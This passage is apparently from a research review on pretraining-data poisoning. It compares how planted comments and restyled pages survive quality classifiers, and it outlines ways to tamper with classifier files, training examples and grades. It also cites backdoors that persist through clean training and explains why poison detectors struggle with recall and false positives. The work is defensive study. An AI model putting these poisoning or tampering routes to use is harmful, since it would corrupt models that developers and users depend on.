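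The restyling experiment, in which 6% of whole pages went from rejected to accepted, can seem to contradict this result. But there are several differences between the two tests:

| | Repeated revision of comments | Restyling |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Graf and colleagues | Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz |
| Text that changed | A comment on someone else's page | The whole page |
| Filters | Extraction, rules, deduplication and Dolma 3's classifier | FineWeb-Edu's classifier alone |
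| Strictness of the classifier | About 47% of the pages that reached it passed | About 9% of FineWeb's tokens pass |
| Use of feedback | Yes | No |
| Result | No significant increase in survival | 6% of pages changed from rejected to accepted |

Someone who controls the whole page can change everything that a classifier scores, while someone who adds a comment can change only part of it. The threshold also matters, because a lenient classifier already passes many pages, and those it rejects may be far below the threshold. A strict classifier rejects many reasonable pages, some of which need only a modest increase in score to pass. The two results are therefore consistent, and together they suggest that adapting to a quality classifier is more useful to people who publish whole pages than to people who post comments.

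Adaptation might achieve more than 6%, because Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz applied one style to every page and did not use the scores to improve the results. However, the 6% does not account for the rest of a pipeline, which would have removed some of the pages.

Keeping a classifier secret might not prevent this kind of adaptation, because restyling required no access to the classifier. A private classifier trained in a similar way could also score encyclopedia prose higher, and an attacker could guess this. Secrecy would matter more if detailed feedback greatly improved an attacker's results, but it did not do so for comments in the one experiment with feedback.

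Graf and colleagues tested revision against only one pipeline and changed only the wording of comments. They also expect attackers to choose their target sites strategically, which might help more than better wording. Nobody has yet compared an open pipeline with a secret one under the same attack, so it is unknown how much openness helps attackers.

### Tampering with the filter itself

An attacker might try to change the filter instead of writing text that it accepts. Graf and colleagues excluded this from their study by assuming that the attacker has no access to a developer's code, data or infrastructure. Such tampering seems possible given how developers build and distribute classifiers, but these experiments have not demonstrated it.

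The potential damage depends on what share of pages the classifier normally rejects. If someone altered Dolma 3's classifier to accept every page with a certain phrase, planted comments with that phrase would still have to survive extraction, the rules and the language filters. Without the classifier, 11.6% of pages with planted comments passed the filters, compared with 5.5% with it, so the tampering would roughly double the number that got through. DCLM's classifier keeps only a tenth of the pages that reach it, so a similar change there could increase the number up to tenfold.

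The number of classifiers an attacker must alter depends on how the developer combines them. If the developer keeps every page that at least one classifier accepts, the attacker needs to alter only one. In Nemotron-CC, for example, a top score from one altered classifier would put a page in the highest group and exempt it from the rule-based filters. If every classifier must accept a page, altering one isn't enough.

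The reverse holds if the attacker wants to keep text, such as accurate criticism of a company, out of a corpus. One altered classifier could block a page if every classifier must accept it, but the others could still let it in if only one needs to. No simple rule protects equally well against planted text and suppressed text.

An attacker could tamper with a classifier in at least three places:

- **The released file.** Developers often download a classifier from a public account on Hugging Face. Ostendorff, for example, used DCLM's classifier from the account of the research group behind it, but took the fastText imitation of FineWeb-Edu's from an independent developer's account. Someone who gained control of an account could replace the file.
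- **The training examples.** Some of DCLM's good examples are popular posts from a public Reddit forum, where anyone can write. New posts can't affect the classifier that DCLM has already released, but they could affect one that a developer trains on newer posts.
- **The grades.** FineWeb-Edu's classifier learned from Llama's grades for 410,000 pages. Someone who altered enough of those grades before training could shift the classifier's preferences.

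Replacing the classifier file would affect only later downloads. It would not affect developers who already had a copy or who trained on a finished dataset such as FineWeb-Edu. A developer can also detect a replacement by comparing the file's checksum, a short number computed from its contents, with the published one. But if someone altered the training examples or grades before the release, the checksums would match, because the published one would have been computed from the altered classifier.

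Altered grades could spread further than a replaced file if other teams reused them. How far depends on which parts of the recipe a team copies. Su and colleagues trained two classifiers on grades from models other than Llama. Altered Llama grades would not have affected those classifiers, but altered sample pages might have.

It is unclear how many grades an attacker would need to change. FineWeb-Edu's classifier computes a weighted sum of about 768 numbers that describe a page, so it can't learn an exception for one phrase as easily as a larger model could. Raising its score for one rare subject would probably also raise the scores of related pages. DCLM's fastText classifier learns a separate list of numbers for individual words and short sequences, so it may be easier to raise its score for pages that contain a particular phrase. A research team could easily test either classifier, since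 the training methods are public.

The closest evidence concerns ordinary errors. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz trace much of the classifiers' weakness to overgenerous grading by language models, an error that spread without an attack. Deliberate changes could spread the same way, and the usual benchmark comparisons would probably not reveal them if they affected only a few pages.

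## Screening for poison and varying the pipelines

The existing filters don't screen for planted text, but developers could add a check for it when extracting text from a page, when filtering documents, or after training. Developers could also use filters that differ from one another, so that one planted text is less likely to pass them all.

### Treating comments separately

Most of the filters score a page and its comments together, so a planted comment usually passes whenever the page around it does. Graf and colleagues propose three changes to the pipeline and several for website owners, but did not measure their effects. The table shows what each change should do, judging from how the pipelines work.

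| Change | Should catch | Would miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The extractor removes comments | Text planted in any comment section it recognises | Planted articles, wiki edits, many forum posts | Useful comments and answers |
| The developer filters comments separately from the page | Repeated, very recent or badly written comments | A single well-written comment | New filters and thresholds for short text |
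| Pages with open comment forms get less weight | Comments posted without an account | Attackers who have accounts or their own sites | Less weight for the articles on those pages |
| The developer compares snapshots of a page | Comments added since an earlier crawl | Comments already present at the first crawl | Extra processing and many false alarms |
| The site requires accounts, limits posting or moderates | Automated mass posting | Slower, manual posting and whole planted pages | Work for site owners and fewer comments |

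Removing comments is the simplest change, since Trafilatura and Resiliparse already have a setting for them. If better extraction cut the share of planted comments that survive from 71.9% to 5%, HalfLife's overall estimate would fall from 0.13% of crawled pages to about 0.01%. But some user-written text is valuable. DCLM's classifier learned from explanations on a Reddit forum, where posts and replies are the main content.

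Filtering comments separately would keep more of that text and improve deduplication. MinHash misses a comment copied onto unrelated pages because it compares whole pages. It would match the copies if it compared comments with each other, though it would still miss reworded ones.

Giving less weight to pages with open comment forms would affect little of the web. By Graf and colleagues' counts, about 23% of pages with comments accept them without an account, and these pages make up under 1% of all crawled pages. If a developer sampled them at a tenth of the normal rate, 250 planted comments would become about 25 in the training text, and an attacker would have to plant ten times as many to compensate.

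Comparing snapshots gives weaker evidence, because honest gardeners also add comments between crawls. A new comment can mark a page as higher risk, but it doesn't prove that an attacker posted it. FineWeb's developers process each snapshot separately, so comparing them would take an extra step.

Website software may be the most efficient place for a fix, because one change to a widely used program could affect many sites. WordPress runs on 85% of the pages where Graf and colleagues found comments, and on 79% of those with open forms. If every WordPress site required an account to comment and attackers didn't create any, the share of crawled pages from which a planted comment reaches the corpus would fall from about 0.03% to 0.006%. It is optimistic to assume that attackers wouldn't create accounts, so the actual reduction would probably be smaller.

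### A filter built for one subject

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) provide good evidence that a purpose-built filter can remove a chosen subject from pretraining data. They wanted a model to learn as little as possible about biology that might help someone build a weapon. They measured how much it learned with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of related but harmless knowledge.

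Their filter has two stages:

1. **A list of terms.** A Llama model extracted key terms from 24,453 relevant papers. A program then searched every training document for these terms and kept any document with fewer than two of them. About 92% of the pretraining documents passed at this stage.
2. **A classifier.** A small language model, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, scored the remaining documents to separate the unwanted subject from ordinary biology.

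The classifier used an estimated 0.83% of the computing that went into training the model. It needed so little because simple word searches had already dealt with most of the documents.

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion came from DCLM, and they filtered these with the list of terms alone, which removed 8.42% of the documents. For the last 50 billion, they compared the list alone, which removed 9.36% of the documents, with the list and classifier together, which removed 4.96% because the classifier cleared nearly half of what the list had caught. They replaced the removed text to keep the amount of training the same.

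The filtered models did much worse on the biology test, in some versions almost as badly as random guessing. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a shorter account by the research group that led the project, reports no notable loss of unrelated knowledge when the team used the classifier for the last part of the data. Filtering all the data with the list alone caused a slight drop on MMLU, one of the general tests. The others covered common sense and reading comprehension.

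The filtered models still had less of the relevant knowledge than the unfiltered one after 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant papers. However, they could use such information when it was in the prompt.

EleutherAI concludes that developers more often filter too little than too much, since removing nearly a tenth of the training documents did the models little harm. The experiment also shows that a developer can start from a shared corpus and add a special-purpose filter.

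### Why poison is harder to find

O'Brien and colleagues knew which subject they wanted to remove, but poison can be about anything. Planted text might recommend a wound paint, praise a car maker or describe a software command. A list of terms covering every possible target would flag most of the web. Filtering may fail even when the subject is known, since EleutherAI notes that it seems to work for this kind of biology but not for toxicity.

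A poison filter also has much less room for error. If a few relevant papers get through a biology filter, the model will probably still know little about the subject. But a few hundred poisoned documents can be enough to plant a backdoor. The number that remain is

remaining = n × (1 − r)

Here n is the number of poisoned documents and r is the filter's recall, the share of them that it finds. A filter with 95% recall would leave 250 out of 5,000. Hu and colleagues used about 500,000 poisoned documents in their main runs, so even 99.5% recall would leave 2,500, and that number still had a slight effect in one of their tests. They conclude that a filter would need near-perfect recall and would have little to look for, because the poisoned documents resemble ordinary technical prose.

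False alarms are another difficulty. The share of flagged documents that really are poisoned is

precision = p × r / (p × r + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the share of documents that are poisoned, and f is the false-positive rate, the share of harmless documents that the detector flags. The table assumes a corpus of 10 billion documents, 5,000 of them poisoned, and a detector that flags 95% of the poisoned documents.

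| False-positive rate | Harmless documents flagged | Share of flagged documents that are poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 million | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 1 million | 0.5% |
| 0.0001% | 10,000 | 32% |

*Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) describes the same problem for systems that look up documents to answer questions. When attacks are rare, false alerts outnumber real ones unless the false-positive rate is extremely low.

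How much this matters depends on what the developer does with the flagged documents. If the developer deletes them, a false-positive rate of 1% may be acceptable, since pipelines already discard far more, though deletion would do more harm if the false alarms were concentrated in one subject or language. The same detector would be almost useless for investigating an attack, because nobody can read 100 million documents to find 4,750 poisoned ones.

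No one appears to have published a false-positive rate for any detector on a web-scale pretraining corpus. The closest evidence, from retrieval systems and fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples), is mostly discouraging.

Many detectors look for unusual text, but fluent poison often isn't unusual. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026), researchers mixed 100 poisoned fine-tuning examples with 5,040 harmless ones, then tried three anomaly detectors and a language model as a judge. Most configurations found none of the poison. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) reports a test in which researchers deleted the half of the training examples that the model predicted worst. This removed 48% of the poisoned examples, about as many as random deletion would.

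*Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) tests perplexity, a common filtering signal, on user-written web text. It compares 300 snippets that contained planted text with 300 clean ones. The planted text made the snippets more predictable, so a filter that rejected high-perplexity text would tend to discard honest comments and keep the poison. Rejecting low-perplexity text instead wouldn't help much, because perplexity separated the two groups poorly, with an AUC below 0.68.

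A developer could instead train a classifier on known poison. The same paper raises three objections: no suitable set of labelled examples exists, attackers can change their methods faster than developers can retrain the classifier, and the classifier would wrongly remove honest discussions of products. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports fine-tuning experiments in which even defences set up with exact knowledge of what to look for did not reliably remove the poison.

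These experiments used smaller and more uniform datasets than a web corpus. Finding poison by looking for unusual text may be even harder on the web, where much harmless text is also unusual. Rewriting the data avoids the need to identify poison. *Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026) proposes this for fine-tuning data, but when Graf and colleagues tested rewriting on web pages, about two thirds of the plain false claims remained.

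Hu and colleagues think it is more practical to monitor what an agent does after release. Whatever the trigger, their backdoor works only if the agent runs a command. A developer can restrict the agent's permissions, run it in an isolated environment, or ask a person to approve risky commands. These measures would not stop a model from favouring Citroën over Renault, because a biased answer doesn't involve a command.

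### Shared repairs and open audits

The case for shared tools is strongest when developers know what to fix. If the maintainers of Trafilatura and Resiliparse improved how these programs handle comments by default, the new default could protect later users of the FineWeb, DCLM and Dolma 3 pipelines.

Outsiders can also test open filters. Graf and colleagues could measure how often planted comments survived filtering because the Dolma 3 filters are public. Other researchers restyled pages to test FineWeb-Edu's and NVIDIA's classifiers, and ranked exam questions with DCLM's classifier. All found weaknesses that the developers' own benchmark scores would not have revealed.

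Most developers don't allow such tests. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026) reviewed 55 technical reports on language models and datasets to learn how developers remove harmful text. They found that most recent models come without the code needed to reproduce the filtering. The reports for Claude, GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3, among others, did not describe a filter for harmful text. EleutherAI suggests that companies keep these details private because of competition and the risk of copyright lawsuits.

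On current evidence, opening the filters seems to help defenders more than attackers, at least against planted comments. Audits have already found several flaws. Attackers can study the filters too, but in the one test of repeated revision, feedback from the filters did not significantly improve the survival of planted comments.

However, a repair protects only text that developers filter afterwards. If Trafilatura's maintainers change how it handles comments, the existing FineWeb files stay the same. Hugging Face would have to reprocess the old snapshots, IBM would have to rebuild GneissWeb from the new version, and anyone who had trained on either dataset would have to retrain. Meanwhile, other developers could still download or reuse the old files.

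Models are even harder to repair. O'Brien and colleagues quote the International AI Safety Report's warning that nobody can withdraw every copy of a model once its weights are public. Souly and colleagues suggest that continued training on clean text may eventually remove some backdoors, but the ones Hu and colleagues planted survived three more stages of clean training.

If someone identifies a particular planted text, developers may be able to act faster, because they can search an open corpus for it and publish a list of documents to remove without building a general poison detector. Removing those documents wouldn't change a model that had already trained on them.

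### Different filters, same blind spot

Varied pipelines would make it less likely that one mistake affects every corpus, but they can be expensive to build. The FineWeb and DCLM teams each had to train many models to choose their filters. Running an additional filter can take little compute, as O'Brien and colleagues showed, but each team would still have to design and test its own.

Developers sometimes vary their filters for reasons other than security. Reflection, for example, built its own classifier for Beam to get better performance. But a different filter gives little protection if it fails on the same text as everyone else's.

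Suppose five filters each admit 5% of planted documents, with 4 percentage points due to documents that no filter of this kind can recognise and 1 point due to each filter's independent errors. The chance that a planted document enters all five corpora is then about 4%, only slightly below the 5% chance if all five corpora used one shared filter.

Planted comments seem close to this case, because the FineWeb, DCLM and Dolma 3 pipelines all mainly filter whole documents. Handling comments separately would address the weakness directly, even if every developer used the same code to do it.

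Different filters for harmful language can share a bias. Stranisci and Hardmeier ran seven filters on five samples of about 103,000 English web pages each and counted how many mentions of named people each filter removed. Five of the filters target harmful language, two with word lists and three with classifiers. The other two are quality classifiers, one trained to favour pages that resemble Wikipedia and the other pages popular on Reddit.

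The harm filters often disagreed about individual sentences. One classifier, Profanity Check, flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that a fastText classifier flagged. But all five harm filters removed a larger share of the mentions of Western women than of Western men:

| Harm filter | Mentions of Western women removed | Mentions of Western men removed |
|---|---|---|
| Word list used for C4 | 4.2% | 2.3% |
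| Hate-speech word list | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Perspective classifier | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| fastText classifier | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| Profanity Check | 0.89% | 0.21% |

Some of these differences are very small, and part of the gap comes from removing pornography, which a developer may intend. "Pornographic actor" was the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions the filters removed. Still, a filter can make an already under-represented group less visible while removing only a small share of the text. A poison detector could do similar damage if its false alarms fell mostly on certain dialects, forums or political subjects, and a low average false-positive rate would hide this.

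The two quality classifiers had the opposite effect, removing more mentions of men, but they did not work as harm filters. The one trained on Wikipedia kept a larger share of harmful sentences (over 90%; the paper gives both 90.5% and 93.5%) than of all sentences (85%). Adding another quality filter is a poor substitute for a filter designed to find the text that needs removing.

### If developers filter less

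Which filters developers share may matter less if they eventually stop using most of them. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) argue in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* that, with enough computing power, it is best not to filter training data at all.

The researchers took a random sample of about 670 million tokens from DCLM's raw pool and made five filtered versions. The loosest filter, which requires common English words, kept 50.4% of the tokens. The rules from RefinedWeb kept 13%, and the full DCLM-Baseline pipeline kept 2.1%. They then trained models of different sizes on each version, often repeating the data many times, and measured how well the models predicted other text.

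Filtering helped small models and short training runs. But models with at least 330 million parameters eventually got better results from the unfiltered text than from any of the five filtered versions. Strict filters leave a model with little text to learn from, and repeating that text brings diminishing returns. A large model can learn something useful even from poor pages.

Mohri and colleagues repeated the comparison with RefinedWeb's filters on samples of up to 10 billion tokens to estimate what would happen with the full pool of 240 trillion. They measured training compute with a standard approximation:

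C = 6 × M × N

Here M is the number of parameters, N is the number of training tokens, including repeats, and C is the number of arithmetic operations. They estimate that unfiltered text would overtake RefinedWeb's selection at about 10^30 operations. That is roughly 2,000 times their figure for the largest current pretraining runs, and ten times a forecast they cite for 2030. The estimate extrapolates far beyond fairly small experiments, so the true crossing point could be quite different. For now, developers have good reason to filter.

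Mohri and colleagues also added junk documents on purpose. Those made of random strings did little lasting harm to large models, and those with their words in random order even improved some of the larger ones. But they did not test poison, which will probably behave differently because poisoned documents repeatedly link a trigger to a response or a company to a claim, while random strings don't teach a model anything consistent. In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, a large amount of clean text did not cancel out that kind of link.

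Mohri and colleagues expect a model to learn the wrong capital of France if enough documents state it, but they consider such errors rare in Common Crawl. For questions in college biology, a language model found an average of 2.67 documents that supported the correct answer and 0.17 that contradicted it. These figures are reassuring for well-known facts, but less so for a claim about one brand of wound paint, because few other pages may discuss it.

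Less filtering would let more planted text through. If a developer used Dolma 3's extractor but none of its filters, HalfLife's estimate would rise from 0.13% of crawled pages to about 2.4%, or 18 times as many. The increase would probably be larger for garbled poison, which the existing rules and classifiers are best at removing. A developer could drop the quality filters and still remove comments or search for known poison, since these steps serve a different purpose.

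Dropping the filters would also remove most of the differences between corpora. Five developers who trained on the same unfiltered snapshots would all get the same planted pages, as if they had shared one filter that accepted everything.
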